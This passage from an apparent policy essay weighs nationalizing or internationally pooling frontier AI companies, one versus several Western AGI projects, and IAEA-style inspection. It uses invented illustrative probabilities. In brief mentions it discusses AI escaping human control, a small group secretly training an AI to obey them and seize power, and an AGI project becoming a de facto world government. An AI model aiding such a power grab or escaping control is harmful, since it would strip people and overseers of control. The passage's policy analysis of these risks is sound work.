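| Main source of delay | Courts and company boards | Export licenses, secrecy rules and national parliaments |

Nobody can fill in this table from the 2026 talks, because no government got as far as the vote. Some entries in both columns would probably prove true. Washington could remove several of the obstacles in the right-hand column, since it already controls export licenses, clearances and many of the permits for power and construction. If it bought the companies but left those rules unchanged, its allies would still face those obstacles.

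The size of each obstacle also depends on the political situation. If the governments have a 5% chance of agreeing to pool and, once they agree, a 40% chance of getting what they need from the companies, the chance of a working project is 2% (5% × 40%).

| Situation | Governments agree | Companies' AI is obtained | Working project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Ownership problem solved | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
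| Governments more willing | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| After a serious AI accident | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Same accident, ownership problem solved | 80% | 90% | 72% |

On these invented figures, solving the ownership problem would add only 2.5 percentage points today, but 40 after an accident. Private ownership could therefore suddenly become the main obstacle. A government that expected such a crisis would have reason to prepare a compensation law and option contracts, even if it did not yet want to pool. The calculation treats the two chances as independent, so it understates the companies' importance if their lobbying is partly why the first is so low.

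### Ackerman's case for nationalization

Whether governments should remove the obstacle is a separate question. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 30, 2026), Ackerman describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few very rich people. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The public cannot see inside the companies, so it cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors.

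Ackerman also attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, under which regulators would block the release of any model that risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms acceptable. But he has good reason to ask why a company should help choose the threshold.

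Ackerman republished the column three days later as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), adding that ownership of AI is a "sovereignty question" and that the present owners should get nothing. Neither the Fifth Amendment nor the Defense Production Act, which he wants to use, allows the government to take the companies without compensation. He was more cautious in his 2025 essay, where he conceded that the act might not allow outright nationalization and suggested that Congress restore the lapsed requisition power. He also proposed waiting until the companies needed a bailout, when the government could demand terms close to confiscation. In December 2026, with investors paying record prices for Anthropic, a bailout looks far off.

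Other supporters of public ownership rely less on danger. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own AI companies because they built their products from the collective work of humanity. Senator Sanders has used a similar argument for his proposed 50% public stake. This argument supports sharing AI internationally better than it supports American ownership, because people all over the world wrote the books and web pages that AI was trained on. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue from the companies' history. The founders of OpenAI, and later Anthropic, feared what profit-seeking companies would do with AI, but market pressure then turned both into companies that protect investors' future gains. If market pressure overcame good intentions at both companies, new promises from private companies are weak protection.

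### Thierer and Sacks on state control

Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which technical ideas will work, so many firms should try different ones and let customers choose. If the government owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which research and firms to support, and companies would put more effort into pleasing politicians. Thierer thinks general taxes or ordinary regulation could deal with public concerns at less cost.

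He notes that the Trump administration recently used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government that owned an AI developer might likewise keep an outdated data center open in a politically important state. A shared project could make this problem worse, since every member would want jobs and contracts. The European Space Agency, for example, tries to return contracts to its members roughly in proportion to what they pay.

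David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, worries more about power than efficiency. He warned in June that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. As Ma reports, Sacks fears a "central government AI" that could rewrite history, enforce political conformity, watch Americans on a huge scale and make people's access to services depend on approved behavior. In his view, beating China would not be much of a victory if the United States ended up with a similar system of control.

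### What the two sides can answer

Ackerman could reply that frontier AI is hardly the open market Thierer describes. A newcomer would need many billions of dollars to join the five leading American developers. But five competitors still test more ideas than one would, and customers can switch between them. So the innovation argument is weaker for frontier AI than for ordinary software, but it still has some force.

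Many of Thierer's examples of political abuse also involve private companies. He says private airlines captured the Civil Aeronautics Board so thoroughly that its chairman, Alfred Kahn, decided to abolish it. The head of the Federal Communications Commission threatened the licenses of private broadcasters over their news coverage. Officials can abuse power over companies they don't own, as a California judge found they had done with Anthropic in 2026. These examples are reasons not to give officials too much discretion, whether through ownership or regulation.

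Government ownership would still make such abuse easier. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and sue it because its own directors ran the company, whereas directors appointed by the president would probably not have sued. Ackerman distrusts the security agencies, but his 2025 plan would have given the military operational control of data centers. A later president could use that control in ways he would hate. His supporters would need to explain how courts, Congress or an independent board would restrain a government that owned the most powerful AI.

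A shared international project could provide some of that restraint. If allied governments each had a veto over certain uses, as the governments of Urenco's owners do over centrifuge exports, one president could not simply turn the system against political opponents. This answers Sacks better than purely national ownership does. The protection would depend on the partners' ability to see what the system was doing, and it would fail if they all wanted more surveillance.

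### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the related question of whether the United States and its allies should have one AGI project or several competing ones in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They conclude that the effects on power, racing and security do not all favor the same option.

A single project would concentrate power in three ways. It would have no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best AI widely, so everyone else would have weaker tools. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can supervise one project more closely than five. In the worst case, a small group could secretly train the AI to obey them and use it to seize permanent control. Independent experts would be more likely to notice this if there were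 several projects.

Pooling development in one project would reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can compete with each other, and good regulation could slow separate companies too. Competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine one another's models and want to look responsible.

Merging American AI companies could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Suppose American companies are 24 months from AGI and Chinese companies are 36, a 12-month lead. A merger that combines the American companies' chips might cut their time to 18 months and increase the lead to 18, leaving more time to pause for safety work. But if China responds by merging its own developers and cuts its time to 30 months, the lead is 12 months again, and both sides reach AGI six months sooner. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project,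 or political leaders who had justified it as a way to beat China might refuse to pause.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money and government help to secure them, but it would also be a more attractive target. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources and motivation to keep trying. They also think the government could require strong security at several companies without merging them.

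The two researchers tentatively conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it could concentrate power. They stress that they could easily be wrong, and later events have weakened two of their assumptions. The memo on Chinese theft casts doubt on how well separate companies can protect their models. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is far from the effective regulation they thought feasible.

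Their conclusion also depends on how dangerous AI is. They put the chance of disaster from AI that escapes human control below 10%. Someone who shares Hubinger's higher estimate could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer one project. Critics add that each separate project is another chance to build something catastrophic. If five independent projects each had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single project would be safer if its risk was lower than that. The gap between five projects and one would shrink if the five used similar methods, since they would then tend to succeed or fail together.

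Careful design might keep some benefits of both arrangements. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then give several private companies access to slightly weaker models to adapt and sell. This would limit the project's control over customers. But they have seen no plan that would clearly stop a very powerful project from ignoring the limits placed on it.

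A project with many member states would face the same problem on a larger scale. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. A country outside the project would then lose much more than access to a useful product. This is a reason to include many countries, but also to be very careful before creating the project.

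### Inspecting companies without owning them

Some opponents of a "CERN for AI" would prefer an agency like the IAEA. States would agree on limits for all developers, such as a ban on training models above a certain capability without proven safeguards, and write them into national law. International inspectors would check that developers complied. These opponents argue that AI safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, so another laboratory would not help much. Their argument is less convincing if researchers do not yet know how to make advanced AI safe, because inspectors can only apply tests that already exist.

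Private ownership is not a major barrier to inspection. The IAEA inspects reactors owned by private electricity companies in Japan. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit private chemical plants, including American ones. The main American chemical industry association supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it in 1997. Congress then passed a law that lets officials get a warrant if an owner refuses entry.

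The same law lets the president turn inspectors away for national security reasons and forbids them to send samples abroad for analysis. In this case, private owners accepted international inspection and the American government restricted it. But the chemical companies had less to lose than an AI developer would, because most of them did not make weapons and the treaty left their main business alone.

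Inspection would also be cheap. The IAEA's regular budget is roughly half a billion dollars a year, while buying three American AI developers would cost trillions. The companies would keep their models, staff and customers, so the government would probably owe them little or no compensation for routine inspections.

AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a limit on computing power becomes outdated as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, after two years a developer could build a forbidden model with a ninth of the computing power, well below the original limit. An inspection agency would have to keep lowering the limit or test what models can do. It could also miss secret sites. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared sites but missed a large hidden weapons program. An AI agency would need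 to track chips from the factory onward, and the US and China would both have to allow it.

If it worked, such an agency could assure other countries that American and Chinese developers were staying within agreed limits and testing their models properly, but it would not give those countries a share of the profits or a say in what the companies build next. The US government's order in June 2026 to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models would not have broken any of these limits or testing rules.

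Partner states could ask for guaranteed access in the same treaty. The nuclear system has a modest version of this. Countries that give up nuclear weapons are supposed to get help with peaceful uses such as medicine and power, but in practice the supplier countries still decide which sensitive technology to sell and to whom. A country that wanted dependable access to advanced AI would therefore need an enforceable contract or its own copy of the weights, and one that wanted a say in how AI develops would need a vote in the organization that trains it.
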